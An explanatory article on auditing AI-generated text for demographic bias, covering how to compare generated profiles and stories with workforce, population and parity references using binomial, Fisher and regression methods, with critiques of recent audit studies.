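# Testing Generated Text for Demographic Bias Against Census and Survey Proportions

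## What the audit compares and how it proceeds

A demographic audit of generated text compares the people a language model writes about with the people in a stated population. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text in reply to a written request called a prompt. Suppose an auditor asks a model 50 times for a short profile of a software developer in the United States, and 16 of the 50 profiles (32%) describe women. About 20% of software developers in the American workforce are women, so the auditor would expect about 10. The auditor wants to know whether the difference between 16 and 10 is too large to be explained by chance and, if so, what follows from it.

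The 50 profiles are an invented example, but the workforce figure is real. *Generating the Modal Worker*, an audit by van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), takes it from the 2023 averages of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). According to a fact sheet from the Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR, 2026), women are 20.5% of full-time developers. Real models can produce shares much further from the workforce figure than the example's 32%. In the audit, 85% of the software developers generated by Google's Gemini 2.5 were women.

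From here on, the 20% is the reference proportion, the 32% is the observed proportion, and the gap of 12 percentage points between them is the deviation. The deviation only describes a difference, so calling it unfair requires a further argument for why the output should have matched that reference.

### Why a model has a rate at all

An auditor can ask a model for a profile of a developer ten thousand times and get a different developer most times. The profiles vary because the text is generated one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word, with some randomness at every step. The model computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Early in a profile, the software may draw "Sarah" or "Michael", and the pronouns that follow will usually match the name.

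Together, these draws give every complete text some probability under that prompt. The model's rate of women for that prompt is the sum of the probabilities of all texts in which the developer is a woman. There are too many possible texts to compute this sum directly, so auditors estimate it from a sample, much as a pollster estimates a vote.

Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, checked that the gender and ethnic shares in generated stories were stable enough to estimate. They repeatedly ran one prompt for stories about people at work. As the stories accumulated, the confidence interval around each share (the range of values that fit the data) narrowed around a stable value. They concluded that the patterns were not sampling noise, which seems right. They also traced the patterns to the training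 data, which repetition alone cannot establish.

A model's rate of women among engineers is measured under one prompt wording and one group of settings, and it can change with either. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, sampled 9,600 stories about workers of unstated gender from OLMo 3, an open model, at four stages of its training. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly random sampling favours the most likely pieces of text. Raising it by one standard deviation cut the odds of a female character by 29%. Giving the character a university degree roughly doubled those odds.

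Some rates are at or near 0% or 100%. van der Linden and colleagues generated more than 1.5 million profiles across 41 occupations with four models that newer releases have since replaced. With DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, every profile in the typical occupation had the same gender. GPT-4 was nearly as uniform, and Gemini 2.5 gave the more common gender to 89% of the profiles in its typical occupation. A mixed result such as 16 women in 50 would have been unusual from the first three models. When a model gives every profile in an occupation the same gender, the audit mostly records which gender that is.

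### The steps in order

1. State the question, naming the model, the role, the group and the place. Here: does this model, given this prompt, produce women software developers at the rate at which women hold that job in the United States?

2. Choose the kind of reference. A workforce share is one option and an equal split is another. The choice should come before anyone looks at the output, because 16 women in 50 is above the workforce share and well below half. An auditor who chooses afterwards can choose the verdict.

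3. Find the figure. For American occupations the usual source is an annual BLS table that lists the percentage of women, and of several racial and ethnic groups, in each detailed occupation. Small occupations, such as fire inspectors, have dashes in place of percentages.

4. Generate the texts. van der Linden and colleagues used one fixed request for a profile of a person with a given career "in the United States". They sent it 10,000 times per occupation to three of their models and 1,000 times to the fourth, each time in a fresh conversation so that earlier profiles could not influence later ones. Other auditors ask for fiction. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of animal stories, notes that short stories are a frequent test case even in research with no particular interest in fiction.

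5. Label the people. A profile may carry a field for gender, which makes this easy. Stories do not, so Gadhia and colleagues had a second language model read each one and class its subject as male, female or unstated.

6. Test whether the observed proportion differs from the reference proportion by more than chance would explain.

7. Interpret the result. Gadhia and colleagues found that OLMo 3 wrote women more often than their workforce share in all but the most male-dominated occupations. They treat the labour statistics as a reference point and expressly not as a target for models, so their finding locates the output without calling it too high.

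Most disputes about such audits concern the second and seventh steps. The sixth step is the most mechanical, and its terms are the easiest to misread.

### What the test asks

The test begins by assuming the null hypothesis, which in the example is that the model's true rate of women developers under this prompt is exactly 20% and the six extra women appeared by chance. The test treats the workforce figure as fixed.

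If the null hypothesis were true of a model and many auditors each collected 50 profiles from it, their counts of women would vary around 10. About 95 in every 100 auditors would find between 5 and 15. The observed count of 16 is just outside that range.

A p-value expresses the same comparison as one number. The American Statistical Association (ASA, 2016) informally defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result equal to or more extreme than the one observed. For the developers, it is the probability that a true rate of 20% would yield a count at least as far from 10, in either direction, as the observed 16. The binomial test, used for counts of yes-or-no outcomes, gives a p-value just under 5%. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%, so this result barely qualifies and would not have with one fewer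 woman.

The calculation behind the 5% assumes that the model matches the workforce, so it cannot give the probability that the model does. Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists the association's principles, which rule out reading a p-value as that probability or as a measure of how large or important an effect is.

Whether a gap is statistically significant depends on the sample size as well as the size of the gap. With 10 profiles instead of 50, a model with a true rate of 20% would produce three or more women about a third of the time, so an observed 30% would not be evidence of a gap. With 500 profiles, 160 of them women, the observed proportion is still 32%, but a model with a true rate of 20% would almost never produce it by chance. With 10,000 profiles, that model would produce between roughly 1,920 and 2,080 women in 95% of samples. An observed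 proportion of 21% would then be significant, although no reader of the profiles could notice the difference. A larger sample lets the auditor detect smaller gaps, but the auditor must still decide whether they matter.

### Leaving the group open, or giving it

In the example, the prompt names a job and leaves the developer's gender to the model. Auditors use this open design to answer questions such as "who is the engineer?" Gadhia and colleagues call their version "gender-assumed". Their prompt asks for a story about someone in a given occupation and tells the model to fill in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity. The auditor then counts how often each group appears and compares the resulting proportions with population shares, such as the percentage of women among American engineers.

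The group-given design reverses this, so the prompt states the group and the auditor counts some other trait. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models for "a 200 word description of a Hispanic man" and for similar descriptions of other groups. They also asked for the person's religion, politics and several other attributes, mostly chosen from short lists. A second version of the prompt gave only a name, such as Juan, to hint at the group. Llama 3.1 70B assigned Christianity to every person the prompt called Hispanic, and GPT-4o mini assigned Buddhism to 98% of the Asian people.

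To judge such numbers, the auditor needs to know what share of the group has the trait, here the percentage of Hispanic Americans who are Christian or of Asian Americans who are Buddhist. Wang and colleagues took these percentages mostly from opinion surveys and ran a binomial test on each trait, often with 50 texts per group.

Confusing the share of an occupation's workers who are women with the share of working women who have that occupation can invalidate an audit. In the 2025 BLS table, women are 5.1% of the 352,000 firefighters, or about 18,000 people, but only a tiny fraction of 1% of working women are firefighters. The 5.1% figure is the right comparison for a prompt that asks for a firefighter. The smaller figure is right for a prompt that asks for a working woman without specifying her job.

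In a real population the two percentages must be consistent, since both count the same 18,000 women. A language model's percentages need not be, because each prompt has its own probability distribution. When van der Linden and colleagues left gender open, Gemini 2.5 made 78% of its engineers women, compared with 15% in the labour statistics. When Wang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a man's name, it made the person an engineer 95% of the time, compared with 22% for a woman's name. These are different models, so the results do not conflict. But a single model could make most of its engineers women and still rarely describe a woman as an engineer, so a result from one design is poor evidence about the other.

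Gadhia and colleagues ran both designs on the same model and compared the writing itself. When the prompt stated the character's gender, later stages of training made the content of stories about men much more varied but increased the variety far less in stories about women. This disadvantage for women was absent when the model supplied the gender. The group-given design can work without an outside figure, since an auditor can compare the stories about women with the stories about men. The auditor needs a reference proportion only to make a claim about how either group compares with the real world.

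### The origin in image search

Researchers developed this approach on search engines before anyone applied it to generated text. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson studied the images Google returned for job names in July 2013. They downloaded the top 100 results for each job, had three paid online workers label the gender of the people in each picture, and compared the gender shares with the labour statistics. They kept 45 of the 96 occupations that had a usable search term, after dropping cases such as "dishwasher", which mostly returned pictures of machines.

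The pictures matched the real workforce fairly closely, with two distortions. Jobs with a large majority of one gender tended to look slightly more lopsided than they were, and women were somewhat underrepresented overall, so a job held equally by men and women would have shown about 45% women. Kay and colleagues also found that people who saw a doctored page of results shifted their estimates of the real share of women towards the share shown on the page. A single viewing accounted for about 7% of their later opinion. This small effect gives some support to the worry about representational harm, which is harm from how a group is shown or left out rather than from a denied job or loan.

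Audits of generated text adopted the same comparison, and often the same source of figures. Van der Linden and colleagues say they adapted their design from the image-search studies, and they chose their occupations to match those studies. Audits of image generators work similarly. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that Midjourney drew a woman for 11 of 67 job titles, and that women are the majority in seven of those 11 jobs according to the labour statistics.

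The statistics for auditing generated text differ somewhat from those for image search. A search engine returns a ranked list of existing pictures, and Kay and colleagues looked for a pattern across all 45 occupations by regression, a method that fits a curve to many points at once. A text generator creates each person anew by random draws, and the auditor can request as many as the budget allows. There is therefore an actual rate behind the sample, and testing a single occupation becomes practical. The image-search researchers had already left the choice of standard open. They described three options for a search engine (keep the exaggeration, match the workforce, or show men and women equally) and declined to recommend any of them.

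## Choosing between real-world shares, equal shares and other references

The example's 50 software developers include 16 women. At the usual 5% level, that is significantly more than the 10 expected under the workforce share of 20% (p-value about 0.049) and significantly fewer than the 25 expected under an equal split (p-value about 0.015).

Auditors can choose from at least five kinds of reference. The table gives the question each one is used to answer and applies each reference to the example. The figures for human authors and public beliefs are invented.

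| Reference | Question | Result for 16 women in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world share | Does the output match a stated population? | Too many, against 20% |
| Parity | Does the model show the groups equally often? | Too few, against 50% |
| Human-written text of the same kind | Does the model differ from human authors? | No clear difference, if authors make 30% of developers women |
| People's beliefs about the share | Does the output follow public perception? | No clear difference, if people guess 25% |
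| The model's own output for another group | Does the model treat the groups differently? | Unknown without a second set of texts |

Changing the reference turns overrepresentation into underrepresentation, or the reverse, only when the observed proportion lies between the two references. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six recent models 30 times each to create a CEO in the United States. Women made up 77% to 100% of the characters, depending on the model. They are 33.0% of American chief executives and 49.8% of residents, and an equal split would be 50%. Every model was above all three figures, so the choice of reference changes the size of the deviation but not its direction.

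Zheng and colleagues reserve the word "target" for a reference that an auditor has argued the output should match. Auditors often have a reference without having made that argument.

### Real-world shares

A real-world share is the natural choice when the texts will stand in for a population. A company that generates 1,000 imaginary customers to test a product needs them to resemble its actual customers, and an equal split would mislead the company.

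The auditor still has to specify which population to use as the reference. For "a CEO in the United States", it could be the country's chief executives or all its residents. Zheng and colleagues choose the residents for general-purpose prompts. They reason that the characters represent the people of the country named in the prompt, while the job only determines what the character does. Their reference is therefore the same for every job, so about half of the generated chief executives, nurses and firefighters should be women. They would accept the workforce share for a simulated workforce or a historical reconstruction, where the stated aim is to reproduce the actual composition.

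They acknowledge that their premise is open to dispute. Someone who asks for "a firefighter in the United States" may well want a typical one. Most auditors of job prompts have used the workforce share, which, unlike the residents' share, can reveal stereotype exaggeration.

That advantage is easiest to see in the three policies that Kay and colleagues described for image search. They called them models, in the sense of a rule for choosing pictures. Take a job in which 20% of workers are women:

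- Under the stereotype model, the search engine keeps or increases the exaggeration and shows fewer than 20% women.
- Under the reality model, it shows about 20%.
- Under the balanced model, it shows 50%, or at least moves towards it.

Each policy involves a trade-off. Kay and colleagues showed people sets of eight pictures with altered proportions of men and women, and asked them to rate each set and pick one picture for a business presentation. People preferred pictures and sets that matched the job's majority gender, though they did not favour men or women overall. The stereotype model might therefore please users while making their beliefs about the job less accurate. The reality model would have required only small changes to Google's results and might have improved those beliefs. The balanced model would probably lower ratings at first. The researchers suggested that people's expectations,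 and then their ratings, might adjust over time, but measured only the effect of a single viewing.

Only the reality and balanced models supply a reference proportion for a binomial test. The stereotype model describes a departure from reality, so an auditor needs the workforce share to detect it. Suppose women make up about 20% of developers in the workforce, and one language model makes 5% of its developers women while another makes 20%. With enough profiles, a test against parity would find too few women in both. Comparing them with the workforce share shows that the first exaggerates the existing majority and the second reproduces it.

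Van der Linden and colleagues extended the scheme to five patterns, all measured against the workforce share: the output can match that share, exaggerate the existing majority, reduce it, or include a group too often or too rarely across all jobs. The example's 32% women would count as a reduction. Like Gadhia and colleagues, they treat the labour statistics as a baseline rather than an ideal.

### Equal shares

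A reference of equal shares needs no outside data, and it suits an auditor who is concerned with how often readers see each group. It is also easy to define for gender if the auditor counts only men and women. With more categories, each group's share depends on how the auditor divides people into categories.

Dimgba and colleagues, for example, requested stories in batches of 24 and sorted the characters into four ethnic groups, so an equal split means six characters from each group. With five groups, it would have been just under five from each. In their instructions to the models, they tried the words "fair" and "unbiased" before settling on "equal and balanced". When asked what "unbiased" meant, GPT-4 gave several definitions, including "demographically representative", which would have called for a different set of characters.

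Zheng and colleagues extend this objection by noting that an equal split over categories gives each member of a small group more weight than each member of a large one. If a survey records three sexual orientations (heterosexual, gay and bisexual), an equal split would make two thirds of all characters gay or bisexual. If the survey then divides one category into two, the share of characters from that category rises from a third to half, even though the population has not changed.

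The researchers measured how much the choice of reference matters in 51,840 texts covering 12 places and six roles. For the main comparison, their prompts required the models to state each character's race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the models' average divergence was between 0.51 and 0.61 from the resident population and between 0.46 and 0.56 from an equal split. Although these averages are similar, replacing one reference with the other changed the score for a given combination of place, role and attribute by about 0.3 on average. Depending on how much divergence the researchers tolerated, between 12.8% and 40.0% of the combinations changed classification, even though the texts were the same.

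*FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package of bias measures, leaves the choice of reference to the user. It counts words associated with each group and compares the counts with that reference. Its documentation gives the equal split as an example.

In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025), two image generators rank in opposite order under the two references. Contreras requested pictures of people in 25 male-dominated and 25 female-dominated jobs. In the American workforce, men make up an average of 81% of workers in the male-dominated jobs and 17% in the female-dominated ones.

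| Generator | Men in male-dominated jobs | Men in female-dominated jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Nova Canvas | 64% | 37.5% |
| Google's Imagen 4 Fast | 88% | 24% |

Nova Canvas did not differ significantly from 50% in either group, and Contreras gave it the highest fairness score, which measures closeness to parity. Imagen 4 Fast differed significantly from 50% in both groups but was within about seven percentage points of the workforce share in each. It would have scored higher than Nova Canvas if the score had measured closeness to the workforce share.

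The evidence for parity in Nova Canvas is also weak. With 25 pictures, any count from 8 to 17 men passes a test against 50%, so the result fits either parity or a sizeable gap.

A parity test on pooled output can miss stereotypes. Men appeared in 46.7% of the pictures from another generator, Runway's Gen-4, a share not significantly different from half. But they were 96% of the people it showed in male-dominated jobs and 4% of those in female-dominated ones.

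In *SPAGBias*, Su, Lou and colleagues (2026) applied the 50% reference to places instead of jobs. They asked six older language models whether men or women were more likely to be found in a kitchen, a garage, a mosque and 59 other urban spaces. They asked about each space 30 times and ran an exact binomial test on each set of answers, correcting for the number of tests. Before that correction, a split of 21 to 9 is the smallest that is significant at the 5% level. Microsoft's Phi-3 differed significantly from 50% for all 62 spaces and GPT-4 for 55. The most balanced model, a small one from DeepSeek, did so for 32.

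Fifty per cent is a doubtful reference when the question is which gender is more likely to be there. Someone who knows that most beauty salon customers are women should answer "women" 30 times out of 30, and would fail the test. The answers show which gender the model names as the majority, but not what share it assigns to that gender.

Su and colleagues defend the choice by treating the question as a normative task, in which a model should stay neutral or decline to answer. But their follow-up suggests the wording matters. When they added "neither" as a third option, all the models used it, GPT-3.5 more than 80% of the time. The researchers conclude that the extra option hides an underlying bias. Just as plausibly, the two-option version forced the models to make a choice they would otherwise have avoided.

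### Human authors and public beliefs

An auditor of news or fiction may care more about how generated text compares with human writing than with the population. Detectives, for example, are far more common in crime novels than in any workforce, and this is not an error. The reference is then a group's share in human-written texts of the same kind, preferably on the same subjects and from the same period. Fang and colleagues (2024), cited by Van der Linden and colleagues, made such a comparison and found that AI-written news underrepresented women and described Black people more negatively than human-written stories did.

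Comparing generated text with existing writing isolates what the model adds or removes. It cannot show that the model is unbiased, because human writing is itself skewed and a model that copies it exactly will show no deviation. Kay and colleagues warned of the same problem in search engines, where an accurate index of biased material reproduces the bias.

*Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Bas, 2024) is an early example of comparing model output with public beliefs. Bas gave five OpenAI models, all since superseded, short sentences about people at work, such as "Accountant maintains financial records and prepares budgets," and asked whether the subject was male or female. Bas compared the probabilities of the two answers with American labour statistics, people's ratings of how male or female each job seemed, and 50%.

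All five models were closer to the statistics than to the ratings. GPT-4o came nearest to 50%, but it still diverged 90% more from that benchmark than from the statistics.

This is weak evidence that the models follow facts more than perceptions. The ratings date from 2003, but the statistics date from 2023. The raters also used a scale from 1 (mostly female) to 7 (mostly male), and Bas converted their ratings into probabilities. A rater who chose 6 was judging how male a job seems, not estimating the percentage of its workers who are men.

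Kay and colleagues asked people to estimate the percentages directly, and labour statistics accounted for about 72% of the variation in their guesses. When beliefs are that accurate, a model close to either the beliefs or the statistics will usually be close to both, so distinguishing the two references requires jobs that people misjudge. Beliefs can help explain a model's output or predict how readers will react to it, but they are a poor standard of accuracy where good statistics exist.

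### The model's own output

In the group-given design, the model's output for one group can serve as the reference for another. Suppose the auditor requests 50 profiles of a woman who develops software and 50 of a man who does, then counts how many of them lead a team. These numbers are invented:

| Person in the prompt | Leads a team | Does not lead a team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 12 | 38 | 50 |
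| Man | 24 | 26 | 50 |

The model made 24% of the women and 48% of the men team leaders. If its underlying rate were the same for both, the best estimate of that rate would be the pooled one, 36 leaders in 100 profiles. The auditor would then expect 18 leaders in each row, six more than the women's row contains. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions in a small table like this one, gives a p-value of about 0.02.

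Auditors often summarise such a table with an odds ratio. The odds of leading a team are 12 to 38 for the women and 24 to 26 for the men. Dividing the women's odds by the men's gives a ratio of about 0.34, compared with 1 under equal treatment.

Generated text can show no difference between groups and still be far from the proportions in any real population. Suppose that 40 of the 50 people in each row led a team. The odds ratio would be exactly 1, so the test would find no difference between women and men. But if only one in ten real developers leads a team, the model's share of team leaders is 70 percentage points too high for both groups.

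Van der Linden and colleagues collected salaries with their profiles, and in three of the four models the median pay gap between men and women in the same occupation was $0. The labour statistics show a median gap of $7,592 in men's favour across the occupations with usable data. These three models would pass an internal comparison on pay. For many purposes that is the right result, but a researcher who used the profiles to study the pay gap would conclude that there was none.

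A model's own usual output can also serve as the reference. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a study of computer-generated faces, compares the faces a model produces under prompts that name an emotion with those it produces under a neutral prompt. This separates the effect of the emotion word from the model's usual mix of people. The study also compares the faces with United Nations figures for the world population, since the neutral faces may themselves be unrepresentative.

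### Matching the reference to the purpose

Su and colleagues used different references for different tasks, and their results show why a single reference is not enough. They first asked three of the models they tested to act as urban planners and choose between two facilities, such as a sports field and a beauty salon, for a community that was 80% men or 80% women. They held that the residents' gender should not affect the choice, so their reference was an odds ratio of 1. GPT-4's ratio fell as low as 0.

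The researchers then asked the same models to describe the typical users of such places for market research, with the real-world tendency as the reference. The models matched it at most 20% of the time, mostly because they avoided mentioning gender even though it was part of the answer. They had relied on gender in the planning task, where the researchers wanted them to ignore it.

A short guide for four common purposes follows from this:

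- For a simulated population, such as imaginary customers or survey respondents, use the real-world share of the population that the texts stand in for.
- For fiction, use parity if the concern is whom readers see, and human-written stories if the concern is what the model changes. Add the workforce share if the concern is exaggerated stereotypes.
- For a teaching case, such as a patient description for medical students, the lesson decides. Use the real share of patients if students should learn how common a disease is in each group. Use parity if they should learn to recognise it in anyone.
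- For advice to a user, compare the advice given to people who differ only in their group. Population shares matter little here, and a difference is a problem unless the group bears on the right answer, as sex does in some medical questions.

The auditor should record the choice of reference before generating any texts. With 50 profiles, counts from 5 to 15 women pass a test against 20%, and counts from 18 to 32 pass a test against 50%. No count passes both, so an auditor who runs both tests and reports whichever is significant will find a deviation in every model.

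In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) built this order of work into a system for generating images. The user first declares a target, which can be an equal split, published statistics or the user's own figures. The system logs the target, generates pictures in those proportions and then measures the result. Where no statistics exist, as for "a smiling person", it defaults to an equal split over six skin types. Nizam and Davis claim only that other people can see and contest the declared target, not that it is correct.

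An auditor can get the same benefit from a dated note that names the reference, the population it describes and the reason for choosing it. If two references are relevant, the auditor should name both in the note and report the results for each.

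## Whether real-world proportions carry social bias into the test

A model passes a test against the American workforce if 20% of the software developers it writes about are women. Critics object that this base rate, meaning how common a group is in a stated real-world population, may itself result from discrimination. It shows who holds a job but not why. Employers, schools, families and workers' own preferences all help to produce the figure, and the test then measures the model's deviation from it.

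### The objection to base rates

Suppose an auditor in 1970 had tested generated stories about American lawyers. Nearly all lawyers were men, so a model that wrote nearly all of them as men would have passed. The same stories would fail today, because law schools and law firms have since admitted far more women. A pass in either year shows that the stories match the profession, but it shows that they are fair only if the profession was fair.

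A language model can also repeat a skewed picture to far more people than any one employer reaches. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which people who saw no one like themselves in a profession were less likely to think it attainable, and other studies in which role models who broke a stereotype raised people's motivation. These studies all predate chatbots, so they make harm from generated profiles plausible but do not measure it.

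Matching a base rate disadvantages small groups most. Women are 5.1% of American firefighters, and if a model matches that figure exactly, about 59% of readers who request ten firefighter stories will get ten men. If a group makes up 1.6% of the population, a model that matches the base rate will leave it out of 45% of samples of 50 profiles. Because a count of zero is so common at that sample size, the test cannot detect a model that never includes the group. The auditor would need well over 200 profiles before a count of zero became statistically significant.

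In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) use 1.6% as the share of Americans who are non-binary. Two of the three models they tested, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, produced no non-binary workers in any of 63 occupations. An auditor who tested each occupation separately, using 50 profiles for each, would have recorded a pass in all 63.

### The case for base rates

Defenders of base rates reply that an equal split misrepresents the world. Few firefighters are women, so a collection of texts in which half of them are gives a false picture of the job, and a reader who believed it would not see that women face a barrier that needs removing. Bas describes a dilemma in which aiming for neutrality may produce untruthful results, while matching the statistics may perpetuate stereotypes.

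When the texts stand in for a population, the case for using true rates is very strong. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) compares the choices of simulated American voters with those that real voters reported. It counts a group as misrepresented when the 95% confidence interval around the group's error excludes zero. Both models came within 1 percentage point of the reported Democratic share among Black voters. They did worst on Native American voters, overestimating their Democratic share by about 14 points, though the data included only 89 people in this group. An equal split would make no sense as a standard here because groups vote differently, and a simulation that made them vote alike would misrepresent most of them.

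Matching a population's overall figures is not enough for this purpose. *Population Fidelity* (2026) tests models as substitutes for survey respondents and compares them with a baseline that ignores demographic information and always predicts the centre of the survey. Within demographic groups, this baseline scored between 0.82 and 0.94 for accuracy, and the models beat it in only 157 of 4,440 comparisons. Much of the models' apparent accuracy came from predicting values near the centre.

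Defenders also point out that anyone who rejects the base rate must choose another target. The ideal might be the share of women developers in a world without discrimination, but no agency publishes that figure. Choosing 50% assumes that men and women would enter the job equally often in such a world, which may or may not be true. Nizam and Davis let users set the target and acknowledge that their system cannot prevent them from choosing a biased one.

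Critics can answer that using the workforce share as the reference is also a choice. The resident population, which Zheng and colleagues prefer, is just as real and depends much less on employers' decisions, since about half of residents are women regardless of who gets hired. Using it removes most of the objection for women in male-dominated jobs, but doesn't address it for groups that make up a small share of the population.

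Because real-world proportions can reflect social bias, passing the test does not prove that a model is fair. Researchers can still use these proportions as a baseline to measure how far, and in which direction, a model's output differs from them. Van der Linden and colleagues use the labour statistics in this way.

The type of request also matters. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) separates factual questions, based on 19 American social statistics, from everyday scenarios in which a model should not fall back on a stereotype. It also proves mathematically that its measures of factuality and fairness trade off against each other. For example, a model that always gives the one correct answer to a question cannot also spread its answers evenly across groups, but a request for an invented developer has no correct answer, so the model can vary the developer's demographic group without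 saying anything false.

### One story has no proportion

A base rate applies only to a collection, such as the stories one child reads in a year, the profiles a company generates in a batch, or everything a model writes for all its users. A single story about a female firefighter is not inaccurate, since some firefighters are women. The complaint that parity misdescribes the world and the complaint that there are too few women therefore both depend on someone seeing the collection or taking one character as typical.

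Answers that are each reasonable can also exaggerate a majority when taken together. Suppose 80% of developers are men, and a program must guess the gender of a developer picked at random. If it always guesses "man", it will be right 80% of the time. If it randomly guesses "man" 80% of the time and "woman" 20% of the time, it will be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A program rewarded for guessing correctly would therefore always guess "man". If it wrote profiles of developers the same way, each profile would be typical of the job, but together they would describe a workforce with no women.

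This may be partly why language models so often give nearly every profile in an occupation the same gender. It cannot be the whole reason, because that gender is sometimes the minority in the real workforce.

### Shift and exaggeration across 41 occupations

Van der Linden and colleagues measured both tendencies in the four models they audited. They report more than 1.5 million profiles in total, although the run sizes they state add up to about 1.27 million. They included only occupations with at least 50,000 workers.

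In the median occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same gender. The researchers compared the gender variety in all four models' profiles with that in the workforce using entropy, which is 0 when everyone has the same gender and 1 when the split is even. Real occupations average 0.66. All four models produced less variety, with averages from 0.15 for Mistral to 0.45 for Gemini.

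Four models were compared with real-world figures on 41 occupations, for 164 comparisons. In 27 of them (16%), the model's majority gender was the opposite of the real one. Twenty of these reversals gave a male-dominated job a female majority, and seven did the reverse. For example, women are 23% of real chefs but were 59% to 100% of generated chefs, depending on the model. Gemini had the most reversals, with ten.

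These results fail a base-rate test, but if the base rates themselves reflect social bias, it is hard to say what is wrong with the results. The researchers call the overrepresentation of women in high-status jobs ambiguous and possibly aspirational. They are much more definite about Gemini's housekeepers, 99.9% of whom were Hispanic, because that result repeats a stereotype about low-status work.

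#### How the regression works

To find patterns across all the occupations, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts a model's share of a group from the real share. For women it has this form:

log(m / (1 − m)) = α + β(b − 0.36)

Here m is the proportion of women in the model's profiles for an occupation, and b is the proportion of women in that occupation's workforce. The value 0.36 is b for the median occupation. The logarithm keeps the predicted proportion between 0% and 100%.

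The intercept, α, is the model's predicted share at the median occupation. Subtracting the real share from it gives the shift, which measures whether the model shows too many or too few of the group in that occupation. The slope, β, describes how quickly the model's share rises as the real share rises. The researchers convert the slope into a deviation from parity, where parity means the model matches the workforce in every occupation. A positive deviation indicates stereotype exaggeration, in which the model shows even fewer women in jobs with few women and even more in jobs with many.

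The coefficients for all four models together are α = −0.85 and β = 13.26. They imply the following shares:

| Women in the workforce | Women in the profiles, by the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5% |
| 36% | 30% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 80% | 99% |

An occupation that is evenly split in reality becomes nearly three quarters female in generated text, and one where a fifth of workers are women becomes almost entirely male. Individual occupations can be far from this pattern, as software developers are in Gemini's profiles.

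The researchers fitted similar curves for race and ethnicity. The first column below is a plain average over occupations and models, and the other two come from the pooled regression.

| Group | Average gap, in points | Shift at the median occupation, in points | Slope deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | −32.1 | +1.13 |
| Black | −9 | −10.8 | −0.89 |
| Hispanic | +17 | +9.4 | +0.43 |
| Asian | +12 | +3.4 | +2.10 |
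| Women | slightly positive | −6.1 | +0.17 |

The shortfall of White workers is partly an artefact, because the labour statistics also count many Hispanic workers as White, while the models rarely gave anyone two labels. The shortfall of Black workers is smaller in percentage points but larger relative to their real share. The models showed almost no Black workers in most jobs, regardless of their real share, with exceptions such as GPT-4's security guards and bus drivers. This makes their slope deviation negative, which would normally count as a reduction in stereotypes but here reflects their near-absence.

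#### The unexplained sign for women

The shift for women is +10.7 points for GPT-4, +9.1 for DeepSeek, +6.9 for Mistral and −7.6 for Gemini. The simple average of the four is about +5, but the pooled shift is −6.1. The paper does not explain the difference, and its conclusion describes women as overrepresented.

The fitting method probably matters. The main results come from robust regression, which gives less weight to outlying occupations. Those may include the jobs in which Gemini replaced a large male majority with a female one. In the appendix's ordinary regressions, Gemini's shift becomes about +1 point, so the shifts for all four models are positive.

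The size of the shift also depends on where it is measured. The pooled curve crosses the workforce share at about 39% women, just above the median occupation. It is 6 points too low at 36% and 7 points too high at 42%. Because the curve is this steep, a small change in the measuring point can reverse the sign of the shift, so the −6.1 is not good evidence that the models underrepresent women.

A separate problem is that the shifts compare the model with the workforce, while their significance levels compare it with an equal split. The null hypothesis is that α is zero, which on this scale means a predicted share of 50%. In the ordinary regression for GPT-4, the predicted share of White workers is about 28 points below the real share, yet the p-value is 0.85.

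The exaggeration itself is better supported, since the entropy figures and the regression both point to it.

### Associations that are both accurate and harmful

An auditor can look for stereotypes without census figures and then ask people which ones matter. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) did this with more than 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character, such as a low income, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The model supplied everything else, and three other language models then labeled the character's traits in each story.

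The researchers looked for associations in two steps, which are easiest to follow for one pair of traits, income and education:

1. They tabulated the characters' education by the income level in the prompt and tested whether education depended on income at all, using Fisher's exact test with a correction for the number of tests. They kept the table only if the association was at least moderately strong.

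2. They tested each combination in the table, such as low income with basic schooling. They kept a combination if it was significantly overrepresented, again after a correction, and at least twice as frequent as it would be if the two traits were unrelated.

This ratio, called the lift, was about 2.6 for low income and basic schooling, and the association appeared in all 23 models. Lift compares a model's stories with its own other stories, so lift alone cannot be used to distinguish a real social pattern from an invented one.

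The requirement that a combination be twice as frequent also hides most links between jobs and gender. If half of a model's characters are women, even a job held only by women has a lift of exactly 2. Le Jeune and colleagues report that 60% of GPT-5.4's characters were women, which caps the lift for women at about 1.7. A count of associations from this study therefore understates even strong gender stereotypes.

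Across all languages, the two steps produced 784 associations. The researchers recruited 247 people in the United Kingdom and asked them whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype and, separately, whether the pattern was frequent in real-world data. About eight people rated each association. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5, and 118 of the 784 (15%) met that threshold. Each model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations.

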